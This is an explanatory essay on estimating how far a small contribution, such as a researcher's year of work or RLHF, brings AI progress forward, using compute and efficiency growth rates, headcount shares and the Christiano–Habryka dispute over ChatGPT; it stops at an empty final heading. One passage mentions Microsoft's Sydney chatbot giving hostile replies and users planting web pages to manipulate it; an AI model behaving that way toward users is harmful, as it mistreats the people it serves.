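# Estimating how much a small contribution to AI research speeds up AI progress

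## What a speed-up estimate measures

A timeline speed-up is how much sooner AI systems reach a given level of capability because of a piece of work. The work may be a new training method, a paper, a software tool, or a year of labour by one more employee at an AI company. Economists and forecasters usually study the pace of AI progress for the whole field, but the quantities they use (growth in computing power, training efficiency and the number of researchers) can also be used to roughly estimate the speed-up from one person or team, in days, hours or minutes.

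Such an estimate is useful to people who work on AI but worry about it arriving too fast. A programmer might build a tool that helps language models reason through long problems, and find that AI researchers are among its customers. A safety researcher might find a way to make models follow instructions more reliably, which also makes them more useful and so more profitable. Both can describe the benefit of their work, but it also leaves everybody a little less time to prepare for more powerful systems. Whether to carry on depends partly on whether they lose four minutes or four weeks.

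A speed-up estimate compares when AI would first reach a given capability with and without the contribution. For example, if AI would first be able to complete a month-long software project unaided on 1 June 2029 with the contribution and on 3 June 2029 without it, the timeline speed-up is two days. Nobody can observe both scenarios, so at least one of the dates has to come from a model. The capability needs to be specified because a contribution can bring some milestones forward without affecting others. A better way to train models on computer code, for instance, may do little for household robots.

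The size of a speed-up depends a good deal on what other people would do without the contribution. If nobody else ever supplied the missing piece, the difference in dates would be the gross speed-up. More realistically, someone else would have the same idea a few months later, or the company would hire the next candidate on its list, and the remaining difference would be the net speed-up. The replaceability discount is the fraction of the gross speed-up that is lost this way, so net = gross × (1 − discount). A contribution with a gross speed-up of ten days and a discount of 80 per cent has a net speed-up of two days. Someone deciding whether to take a job or release a tool needs the net figure, but the gross figure is usually easier to calculate.

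### Efficiency, effective compute and elasticity

AI developers can get a more capable model by spending more training compute (the arithmetic done to train it) or by using their compute more efficiently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, written A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In its example, matching the accuracy of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text took about one seven-hundredth of the training compute by 2026, so A had risen 700-fold, or around 2.5x a year. The name is slightly misleading, because better training data also raises A. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI argues in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that data may account for most of the gain.

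Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by training compute (T). If a new technique halves the compute that a model needs, its compute-equivalent gain is two, and a company with 10,000 chips can train as though it had 20,000. Cunningham and colleagues note that measured capability has risen close to linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. Forecasters can therefore treat a milestone as a fixed amount of effective compute, which AI can reach through growth in either A or T.

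Elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. If adding one per cent more researchers sped up discovery by 0.5 per cent, the elasticity of the rate of discovery with respect to the number of researchers would be 0.5.

### From a gain to a number of days

Gains in efficiency and compute multiply, so it is convenient to work with natural logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. In these log units a tripling counts as 1.10 and a one per cent gain as almost exactly 0.01. Converting progress to time then takes a single division:

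speed-up in years = change in log effective compute ÷ yearly growth in log effective compute

If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year and training compute grows 4.5x, effective compute grows by 1.10 + 1.50 = 2.60 natural-log units a year, of which algorithms supply 42 per cent. A technique that raises algorithmic efficiency by one per cent for the developer that will reach the milestone first brings the milestone forward by 0.01 ÷ 2.60 = 0.0038 years, or 1.4 days. One that doubles efficiency brings it forward by 0.69 ÷ 2.60 years, or a little over three months. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses the same kind of conversion with rounder numbers. It puts recent growth in effective compute at about 10x a year, so a thousandfold increase counts as three years of progress.

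The denominator should include growth in compute because more chips and better methods would together have produced the same one per cent gain in 1.4 days. If training compute stopped growing, efficiency improvements alone would take 3.3 days to produce that gain, so the speed-up would be 3.3 days. Strictly, the denominator should use the growth rate around the date of the milestone, not the rate when the contributor did the work. Someone who expects chips, electricity or money to run short by 2030 should therefore divide by a smaller number for milestones after that date, and will get a longer speed-up from the same technique.

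The division applies to a one-off step forward, in which effective compute jumps by some factor and then grows as fast as before, so every later milestone arrives the same 1.4 days earlier. With a lasting increase in the rate of progress, the lead keeps growing. For example, if a tool makes algorithmic progress one per cent faster for as long as researchers use it, efficiency grows by 1.11 log units a year instead of 1.10, and the field is 1.5 days ahead after one year and nearly eight after five. Converting a claim that a tool "speeds up AI research by one per cent" into days therefore requires knowing how long the speed-up lasts. A team that works for a year and then disbands raises the rate of progress during that year, and the gain it has made by then remains as a one-off step.

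### Published growth rates

The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fits a statistical law to the performance of past language models. It estimates that better algorithms doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x), which later writers round to 3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x, also based on evidence from 2024.

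In *Training compute of frontier AI models*, Epoch AI recommends a growth rate of 4x to 5x a year for training compute, based on data up to May 2024. The training compute of the ten largest models at any given time grew 5.3x a year from 2010, but only about 4.2x a year after 2018. The 4.5x in the calculation above is the middle of the recommended range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. Using 5x would shorten the 1.4 days to 1.3.

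Both older rates cover the period to about 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that data on training compute since then is scarce. Most newer estimates for algorithms are higher but very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. It then used three families of Llama models, each with one training recipe across several sizes, to estimate how much extra compute raises capability when the methods stay the same. The average was 0.168 points per log unit of compute. Frontier models had gained 0.297 points a year beyond what their compute would explain. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1.77 log units, or about 6x a year. The result depends heavily on which Llama family is used for the conversion, and across the three it could be anywhere from 1x to 50x. Tracking the models with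 the best algorithms at each moment, instead of the most capable ones, raised the central estimate to 9x.

Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI essay is 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x, including gains from post-training (the later stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher estimate. It tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score, and finds that this minimum halves every two months.

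Catch-up rates need care in a speed-up estimate, because reducing the compute needed for an existing capability does not always bring a new one nearer. The clearest example is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho points out that this lowers the compute needed for what the large model can already do, but does not let the developer surpass the large model. A contribution of this kind could have a large compute-equivalent gain and a timeline speed-up of zero.

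With training compute growing 4.5x a year throughout, the choice among these rates has the following effect.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Source | Algorithms' share of progress | Speed-up from a 1% efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | *Algorithmic progress in language models*, rounded | 42% | 1.4 days |
| 6x a year | Ho and colleagues | 54% | 1.1 days |
| 10x a year | Epoch AI | 60% | 1.0 days |
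| 60x a year | MIRI | 73% | 0.7 days |

The last column varies little because the calculation uses logarithms, but it assumes that the size of the gain is constant. If the contribution is instead a fixed share of all algorithmic progress, such as the work of a team that makes up some share of the field, faster algorithmic growth makes the speed-up longer, because algorithms then account for more of total progress. The share in the third column matters most for that kind of estimate. Forethought assumes 50 per cent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 46 per cent, with a range of 31 to 71, for the part of growth in "time horizons" that comes from software. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time.) Tadepalli's rate of efficiency growth is 0.92 log units a year, or 2.5x,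 which is lower than any row of the table, but it is based mainly on the falling cost of running models, which is different from the cost of training them.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether progress can be split into algorithms and compute at all, because some innovations save more compute the larger the training run. In an example Ho relays, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, is 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The increase from 6.3 to 26 required more compute but no new invention. If much of the measured growth in A arose this way, the 42 per cent attributed to researchers includes gains that came from more compute.

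It is unclear how much to lower the 3x estimate. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the conclusions extrapolate from there to 10^23, five orders of magnitude further. Ho also observes that capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most progress comes from scale. Cunningham and colleagues still use 3x in their calibration. Together with 4.5x for compute, it is good enough for a worked example, provided the 42 per cent is treated as open to revision in either direction.

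### Five researchers for one year

Suppose a team of five researchers spends one year improving the methods for training frontier models, in a field of 5,000 such researchers. The 5,000 is an assumed round number, and it may soon be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues report that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, but they caution that employees are not the same as researchers. If the number of researchers grows as fast, five people who make up 0.1 per cent of the field this year would make up 0.03 to 0.05 per cent of it next year.

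Getting from five people to a number of days takes a chain of multiplications:

net speed-up in years = s × e × (1 − d) × k × 1.10 ÷ 2.60

Here s is the team's share of effort, 0.001 in the example. The response of progress, e, is the percentage by which algorithmic progress speeds up when effort rises by one per cent. It equals one if progress is proportional to effort and falls below one if the new researchers repeat what others are already doing. (The long-run counterpart of e, the returns to research effort, measures how far the level of A eventually rises.) The replaceability discount, d, is the share of the work that would have happened anyway, because the laboratory would have filled the five desks with other people or a rival group would have found the same results. The final ratio, 1.10 ÷ 2.60, is the same 42 per cent as before, and it converts a gain in algorithms into time.

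That leaves k, the fraction of the team's lead that survives until the milestone. A lead erodes because researchers can find each idea only once. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount it reads. A team that makes such a discovery early leaves the rest of the field with harder problems. In a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, from which Cunningham and colleagues start, the growth rate of A is proportional to

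L^λ × A^(−β)

where L is research labour, λ allows for duplicated effort, and β is above zero when ideas get harder to find. Once the team has disbanded, L is the same in both histories, but A is slightly higher in the history where the team existed. Growth there is slightly slower, by β per cent for each one per cent of lead, and so the other history gradually catches up. On this model, and with effective compute growing at a steady rate, the same year of work moves a milestone in 2028 by more than it moves one in 2035.

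## Estimates from a share of the field's effort

The simplest way to estimate a speed-up leaves out most of these corrections. It divides the contributor's labour by the labour of the whole field and multiplies by the time worked:

speed-up = (contributor's labour ÷ field's labour) × time worked

This method measures progress in years, so by definition the field makes one year of progress each year. The calculation therefore doesn't require an estimate of how fast AI is improving. If everyone contributes equally, five researchers in a field of 5,000 supply 0.1 per cent of the labour and produce 0.1 per cent of the year's progress. Without them, the field would need another 0.001 years, or about 8.8 hours, to reach the same point.

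Suppose instead that the field includes everyone in the world who does AI research, which might be 300,000 people. The same five researchers, doing the same year of work, then bring AI forward by 8.8 minutes. The two answers differ only because the second field is sixty times as large as the first.

The simple method is equivalent to setting e and k to one and d to zero in the longer formula, and assuming that all progress comes from the people counted. If the count covers only people who work on algorithms, multiplying the result by 0.42, the share of progress that comes from algorithms, corrects the last assumption and gives 3.7 hours or 3.7 minutes. If the count also includes people who design chips and build data centres, multiplying by 0.42 would count the contribution of compute twice.

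### Who belongs in the field

Dividing by 5,000 assumes that the other 295,000 researchers contribute nothing to frontier AI. Dividing by 300,000 assumes that a student who adapts a small model to a single task contributes as much as someone who designs training runs at OpenAI. Neither assumption is very plausible, though the first is probably closer to the truth, because much work in AI doesn't extend what the best systems can do. A start-up may sell a service built on an existing model, and a student may spend six months learning methods that others published years ago. Many researchers spent years training small networks for single language tasks, and larger, general-purpose language models later made much of that work obsolete.

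A compromise is to count a year of work outside the frontier as some fraction, w, of a year at the frontier. The effective size of the field is then 5,000 + w × 295,000, and the estimate for a team depends on whether it works at the frontier.

| Value of an outside year relative to a frontier year (w) | Effective size of the field | Speed-up from five frontier researchers | Speed-up from five outside researchers |
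|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 8.8 hours | none |
| 0.001 | 5,295 | 8.3 hours | 30 seconds |
| 0.01 | 7,950 | 5.5 hours | 3.3 minutes |
| 0.1 | 34,500 | 1.3 hours | 7.6 minutes |
| 1 | 300,000 | 8.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |

The choice of denominator matters most for people at the frontier, whose estimate can vary by a factor of sixty. An average outside team can't get more than about nine minutes from this method unless its work is worth more than an average frontier team's. It would be a mistake for an outside team to claim 8.8 hours by counting only the 5,000 frontier researchers in the denominator, because if those researchers produce all the progress, the outside team's share is zero.

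### How many people there are

Published figures for the leading companies mostly cover total staff. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. The article relays a Financial Times report based on two people with knowledge of the plan, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time staff, though still far fewer than Google DeepMind, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. These figures suggest that the three companies employed more than 10,000 people in total by early 2026.

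The counts are not fully comparable. Epoch AI looks for full-time, permanent staff and, for a company like Google, counts the main AI division. The total therefore includes an accountant at OpenAI but may leave out one who does the same job for Google DeepMind. Companies also differ in what they outsource. New figures appear irregularly, so when Epoch AI calculates revenue per employee for OpenAI and Anthropic, it has to assume that staff numbers have kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months.

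It's harder to say how many of these employees do research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the jobs the companies advertised in early March. Research made up 12 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31 and 28 per cent, after a sharp rise over the previous year.

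If current staff had the same mix as the vacancies, OpenAI would have only about 315 researchers and the three companies together perhaps 1,000, which would give the team of five a speed-up of 44 hours. But 1,000 is probably too low. Denain and Hutcheson caution that vacancies show the roles a company wants to fill, not the staff it has, and that one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none. A company that has recently begun hiring salespeople will have a larger proportion of researchers among its staff than among its vacancies. Many engineers also build the systems that training runs depend on, so leaving them out overstates each researcher's share.

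Dividing by all 10,000 staff would give 4.4 hours, but that counts a salesperson the same as a researcher. It also makes the estimate sensitive to hiring that has little to do with research. If OpenAI grows from 4,500 to 8,000 people within a year, five employees fall from 0.11 to 0.06 per cent of its staff, even if most of the new hires sell software. Other frontier developers, such as Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese companies, would add to either total. The assumed 5,000 is in the middle of the possible totals and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

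The figure of 300,000 is even rougher. It is an order-of-magnitude figure taken from informal online estimates, and there is no agreed rule on whether to count doctoral students, engineers who apply existing models, or academics who work on AI part-time. The table shows that this figure hardly affects a frontier team's answer as long as w is very small.

Growth in the field matters when estimating the effect of a career instead of a single year. If the field starts with 5,000 frontier researchers and doubles every year, a team of five brings AI forward by 8.8 hours in its first year, 4.4 in its second and 2.2 in its third, and its total never exceeds 17.5 hours. If the field stayed at 5,000, the same team would bring AI forward by 88 hours over ten years. Growth this fast can't last, though. According to one projection, if past growth rates continued, Anthropic would employ 14,000 people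 in 2027 and 9.4 million in 2033, more than the entire US technology industry.

AI systems now do some of the research too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers often run several coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) at once. A count of people leaves out this labour, though that may not matter much. If agents double the output of everyone in the field, including the team of five, the team's share is still 0.1 per cent. If everyone else's output doubled but the team had no access to agents, its share would halve and its speed-up would be 4.4 hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to accelerate less than the amount of code or the number of experiments,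 because research has other bottlenecks, so doubling the code a team writes would not double its output.

### A small project and 17 years of life

Prompted by an online argument about a programmer's plan to automate part of coding, one reader made a rough estimate of the effect of a typical small AI project, assuming it took 0.2 years of full-time work, or 400 hours. The reader concluded that the project would bring advanced AI forward and so take a total of about 17 years off the lives of people now alive, averaged over good and bad outcomes. This is around 370 hours of life for each hour of work.

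These figures depend on much more than a timeline speed-up. On the simple method, 0.2 years of work in a field of 300,000 people brings AI forward by 21 seconds. If AI then kills everybody, eight billion people die 21 seconds earlier and lose about 5,300 years of life in total. If the chance of this is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 530 years. With the same population and risk, an expected loss of 17 years corresponds to a speed-up of only 0.7 seconds. The result sounds large because the calculation multiplies a very short time by the population of the world.

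The steps after the first also depend on disputed judgements about risk and value. The calculation's author later noticed that if nobody can change the odds of AI going well, making it arrive sooner might help people now alive, because in the good outcomes they would enjoy its benefits for longer. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone, and a year of life after a good outcome is worth v times an ordinary year. Each year by which AI arrives sooner replaces one ordinary year with a 90 per cent chance of a better one. People now alive gain on average if 0.9 × v is greater than one, which means life must become more than about 11 per cent better. With a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, it would have to become more than twice as good. This ignores future generations and any extra danger from having less time to prepare. But people could accept the 21-second estimate and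 still disagree about whether the project causes deaths or improves lives.

### Objections to the estimate

One commenter objected that only work that moves the frontier matters, and that most such work happens inside the main laboratories. The author found this plausible and agreed that it would make an average over all AI projects a poor guide to this one. It would also mean that the programmer slows AI down by working on a side project instead of joining a laboratory. With w at 0.01, the side project brings AI forward by about 8 seconds, compared with 13 minutes for the same 400 hours at a frontier laboratory. The author pointed out that this comparison applies only if the programmer would otherwise take a laboratory job. If the programmer would otherwise do no work on AI, the side project still brings AI forward by 8 seconds.

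The objection is a good one for most small projects, but it applies less well to a coding tool. Researchers at the laboratories might use the tool to automate part of their work. Its effect would then depend on how much time they saved, and we could infer little about that from the 400 hours spent building it.

The same commenter suggested that the average capabilities project might even slow progress down by distracting people with work that leads nowhere. This is consistent with the numbers. If an hour outside the frontier is worth a hundredth of an hour at it, the whole project is worth four hours of a frontier researcher's time. If laboratory staff together spend more than four hours reading about the tool, trying it and giving up on it, the project will have delayed AI. This could well happen with any one project, but it's less convincing as a claim about the average, because researchers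 choose what to read and presumably find some of it useful. Outside projects can also draw new people into AI, as the commenter acknowledged, and some of those people will end up at the frontier. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence on how often any of this happens.

Another critic thought the reasoning was so broad that it could be used to condemn every improvement in computing. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, at least since Carver Mead realised that transistor patterns did not have to be cut out of film by hand. Better tools of all kinds do eventually contribute to AI, but anyone who counts these indirect contributions also has to count the people who make them. The field then includes chip designers, toolmakers and a good part of the software industry, and a typical project's share of it would be smaller than its share of a field of 300,000.

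Another complaint was that the calculation left out the project's benefits, and that anything looks bad if one counts only the harm. The author replied that the programmer presumably knew the benefits already and had doubted only that the harm was significant. That is a reasonable defence of estimating the harm on its own, but it doesn't show that the harm outweighs the benefits, which the author also thought likely. The objection doesn't affect the timeline step, since a project can bring AI forward by 21 seconds whether or not it is useful.

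A different kind of sceptic, in a separate online debate, thought that the departure of one bright doctoral candidate would make about zero difference to when AI arrives. The same person guessed that AI would arrive 5 to 10 per cent later if a fifth of capabilities researchers left, allowing for diminishing returns and for progress that comes from compute. If the field has 5,000 researchers and the milestone is ten years away, then by that guess 1,000 departures would delay AI by 6 to 12 months, an average of 26 to 53 minutes for each year of work withheld. That may be too little to influence anyone's career, but it is more than zero.

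### Unequal contributions

The estimates so far count every frontier researcher equally, though their contributions differ. An experienced researcher at a well-funded laboratory can test an idea on thousands of chips, using code that colleagues have debugged, while a graduate student may wait days for one small experiment. Researchers also vary in skill and luck. A headcount share is therefore an average over people whose contributions may differ enormously.

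Suppose that 1 per cent of the 5,000 frontier researchers, or 50 people, produce half of the progress. Each of them produces 1 per cent of the total, so a team of five working for a year brings AI forward by 18 days. The other 4,950 people produce the remaining half, so five of them bring it forward by 4.4 hours in a year. The headcount method estimates 8.8 hours for either team, which is twice the right figure for the typical team and about one-fiftieth of the right figure for the exceptional one.

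Papers can differ even more than people in how much they contribute. If the field produces 10,000 relevant papers a year and 20 of them supply half the progress, each of the 20 contributes nine days of progress and each of the others 26 minutes, while the average is 53 minutes. These proportions are invented, but the average will overstate what most contributors did whenever the distribution is strongly unequal.

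The average is still useful before the work begins, when a team can't tell whether it will produce one of the 20 papers. Someone with no reason to think the team is better or worse than others should expect 8.8 hours on average, though the typical result will be about half that. A team with a record of influential discoveries or access to an unusual amount of compute should use a higher figure. It should be careful not to set the figure too high, because it is easy to overrate your own work and famous results tend to get credit that belongs partly to others.

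A more general problem with the method is that shares of credit have to add up to 100 per cent, but gross speed-ups can add up to more. Suppose a technique brings AI forward by ten days and needs both a theorist to think of it and an engineer to make it work at scale. If nobody could replace either of them, removing either one would delay AI by ten days, so each has a gross speed-up of ten days. Equal shares would give them only five days each. Weighting the shares by quality would not help, because raising one person's share lowers the other's. For a few pivotal contributors, then, even a perfectly measured share of effort can understate how much later AI would have arrived without them.

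## Expert guesses: the dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT

Another way to estimate a speed-up is to ask experts to judge one contribution directly. Probably the most detailed public example is an argument from early 2023 about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate or compare a language model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to give answers that get high scores from the second model.

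OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Two months later Paul Christiano, who had worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He had wanted to develop a simple, working way to train AI on human judgement so that researchers could study the harder problems that would remain. Some people who worry about AI risk thought the work had backfired by making language models more useful and profitable, and so bringing dangerous systems closer.

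In a footnote added much later, Christiano estimated his own contribution and called the numbers wild guesses. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He also guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The last two figures are consistent, because a field that moves 0.3 per cent faster for four years ends up 4.4 days ahead. They also imply a contribution well above the average, since 0.3 per cent would be an equal share of the credit only in a field of about 330 people.

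### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought the effect of RLHF was much larger. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which he guessed was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF because he saw no other substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model. He also doubted that others were about to do the same, because more than a year after GPT-3 came out, the only other leading company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI.

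Christiano objected that if people gave out credit on this scale, the total would soon far exceed the credit available. Investors were also responding to GPT-3, Google's models, start-ups with growing revenue and OpenAI's existence. He later pointed out a flaw in this objection. When causes are independent, their variances add up rather than the sizes of their effects. If a hundred independent events each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of 100 × 10², which is only $100 billion. One product could therefore have a $10 billion effect even if many other causes had effects of the same size.

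The two men came closer to agreeing once they compared the $10 billion with a total. Habryka guessed that AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. He thought this could vary by about 50 per cent depending on the market and on which products succeeded, and he attributed half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to products. The $10 billion would be 8 to 20 per cent of the products' share, which he found reasonable for ChatGPT as the most successful AI product up to that time. Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower category of investment, and was happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent in this broader total.

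Another commenter thought the total was too high. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar on salaries, each company would be paying about 55,000 people $300,000 apiece. The companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each, so the commenter guessed that the major companies would invest $50 billion between them. Adding the $100 billion that Habryka allowed for start-ups gives $150 billion, and $10 billion is nearly 7 per cent of that. But a smaller total could also mean that ChatGPT attracted less than $10 billion, so it's unclear whether this correction raises or lowers the percentage.

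Christiano then guessed that 2 to 5 per cent more investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. The simple share method would give 2 to 5 per cent of that year, or 7 to 18 days. His one-year figure is lower partly because he expected diminishing returns and because money can't immediately buy more skilled researchers.

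The speedup also depends on how fast investment is growing. If AI investment doubled every year, a rise of 2 to 5 per cent would put spending 1.5 to 3.7 weeks ahead of schedule. AI would arrive that much sooner only if the other inputs, such as new ideas and trained staff, also came early. Christiano settled on an estimate of one to four weeks for the total speedup from ChatGPT's release, including effects other than investment.

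Habryka put it at 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go much more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, so he gave each extra dollar three to five times the weight. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies far more intense.

| Step | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | about $10 billion | 2 to 5% of total AI investment, which is the same amount |
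| Weight of that money relative to other AI money | 3 to 5 times | no extra weight |
| Speed-up from ChatGPT's release | 8 to 16 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's success | at least half | small, because supervised training would have worked nearly as well |

The weight of three to five in the second row accounts for much of the gap. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by it gives 3 to 10 weeks, which overlaps with the other estimate. Habryka had earlier guessed, in what he called a random guess, that a dollar spent on AI applications shortens timelines a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. If a fifth of all AI money goes to AGI research, the average AI dollar has 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 times the effect of a dollar spent on AGI research, so the AGI research dollar has 3.6 times the average effect. If the share is a tenth, it has 5.3 times the average effect.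 The weight is plausible, but only if nearly all of the extra $10 billion went to AGI research and very little to companies building products on top of existing models.

None of these figures is directly comparable to Christiano's estimate of a few days, which covers one person's work over four years. Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks is for ChatGPT, which many people built. If RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, Habryka's figures imply a speed-up of 4 to 8 weeks from RLHF, which would have to be divided among the people who developed it.

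### Whether supervised training would have done as well

The last row of the table depends on what OpenAI could have used instead of RLHF. The obvious alternative was supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good conversations. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it this way. Habryka replied that good examples are laborious to produce, and that RLHF gives developers finer control over what a chatbot says. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they tended to say controversial things, while Christiano thought it was that their underlying models were much weaker.

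OpenAI had released two models that allow a comparison of supervised training with RLHF. It tuned text-davinci-002 by supervised training on answers that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. The comparison is rough because OpenAI generally trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so other things may have improved between the two.

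InstructGPT, an earlier group of OpenAI models trained with RLHF, produced a more impressive result. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early reaction to their publication, noted that a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) had performed as well as one with 175 billion. However, the larger model was the original GPT-3, which had no comparable tuning. The result suggests that tuning a model on human judgements is very valuable, but it doesn't show how much of that value supervised training could have provided.

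People also disagreed about why the public liked ChatGPT. Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy for anyone to try. Few people had noticed how good language models had become, so many discovered several years of progress at once. A participant in the forum discussion *Have Your Timelines Changed as a Result of ChatGPT?* likewise thought that GPT-3 could already do almost everything ChatGPT did, with more effort from the user. Others remembered a bigger change. One had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on the day it was released.

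One commenter suggested that RLHF might improve a chatbot's typical answers only a little but its worst answers a lot. Companies care a lot about the worst answers when deciding whether to release a chatbot, so a technique that barely raises average scores could still make a chatbot good enough to release.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, seemed to offer a test. It became known by its internal name, Sydney, and was soon notorious for hostile replies. Another forum user guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behavior as evidence that the next-best method produced a chatbot no company could sell. He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix Sydney, and offered to bet that if the company tried supervised training alone, the chatbot's failures would remain far worse than ChatGPT's.

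Sydney is weak evidence, however. The claim about its training was a guess, and one commenter pointed out that it repeated itself in ways that well-made models without RLHF did not, which suggests poor training data. It could also search the web, and some users planted pages there to manipulate it. At most, Sydney showed that careless supervised training was not good enough. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical.

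### Safety researchers as a small share of the field

Christiano also expected any capabilities progress that safety researchers make by accident to be a small part of the total, unless the details of a particular case show otherwise. His reasons were that safety researchers are a small part of the field, they aren't trying to accelerate AI, and the field gets diminishing returns when many people work on it at once.

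He gave figures for this in another online discussion. If 10 per cent of researchers worked on safety without worrying about whether their work made AI more capable, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. Even 10 per cent more people working directly on capabilities would probably add only 3 per cent, because of crowding and the importance of compute. If these effects scale down in proportion, five capabilities researchers in a field of 5,000 bring AI forward by 2.6 hours in a year, and five safety researchers by less than 53 minutes. The capabilities figure is about 30 per cent of the 8.8 hours that the simple headcount method gives.

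Someone else used the same reasoning to defend publishing safety research. The argument assumes that ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, that the two groups are equally able, and that safety research would go half as fast if researchers stopped publishing it. Even moving every safety researcher into capabilities would then speed capabilities up by less than 10 per cent, so publishing less makes sense only if safety research advances capabilities more effectively than capabilities research does.

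Critics thought that a small group could sometimes have a large effect, in the same way that 20 papers might supply half of a year's progress. Their main example was RLHF, since a few people's work had turned a text predictor into a mass-market product. Some argued that people worried about AI risk had unusually valuable ideas, because they had thought seriously about advanced AI while most researchers avoided the subject. Research on the inner workings of language models might also inspire better designs.

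Christiano agreed that safety researchers had plenty of interesting ideas, but thought that most of them made no difference to progress. He thought the field had consistently overrated clever ideas relative to spending more money on larger models. People concerned about safety had, in his view, accelerated AI mostly by correcting this mistake, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. He counted this as deliberate work on capabilities, so he didn't think it showed that safety research has large side effects. He added that the Transformer had come from ordinary language researchers at Google, and that the idea of training it on large amounts of text had come from an OpenAI researcher whose work had nothing to do with safety.

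One critic thought the safety community had done a very significant part of the previous decade's capabilities work, if you count its help in founding the leading AI companies. Even if that is true, the typical safety paper could still bring AI forward by only a few minutes. A researcher can use that estimate to judge the effect of publishing such a paper, but not the effect of starting an AI company.

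Another critic argued that headcounts understate the harm because progress on capabilities is much easier than progress on safety. The reply was that easier progress raises both the amount that a safety researcher adds by accident and the amount that the rest of the field produces, so the speed-up in days stays about the same. The critic would need to show that safety researchers find capabilities progress easier than capabilities researchers do.

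Christiano also argued that much of any delay from avoiding RLHF would have been temporary. Without useful chatbots, people would have underestimated language models for longer and invested less in them. Once they recognized the models' potential, they would have had more room to increase spending quickly, and progress would have caught up. By this argument, a one-week speed-up in 2022 could shrink well before AGI arrives. He did not estimate how much would remain, saying only that this and related effects cancelled most of the benefit of going slower.

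### A guess about a whole company

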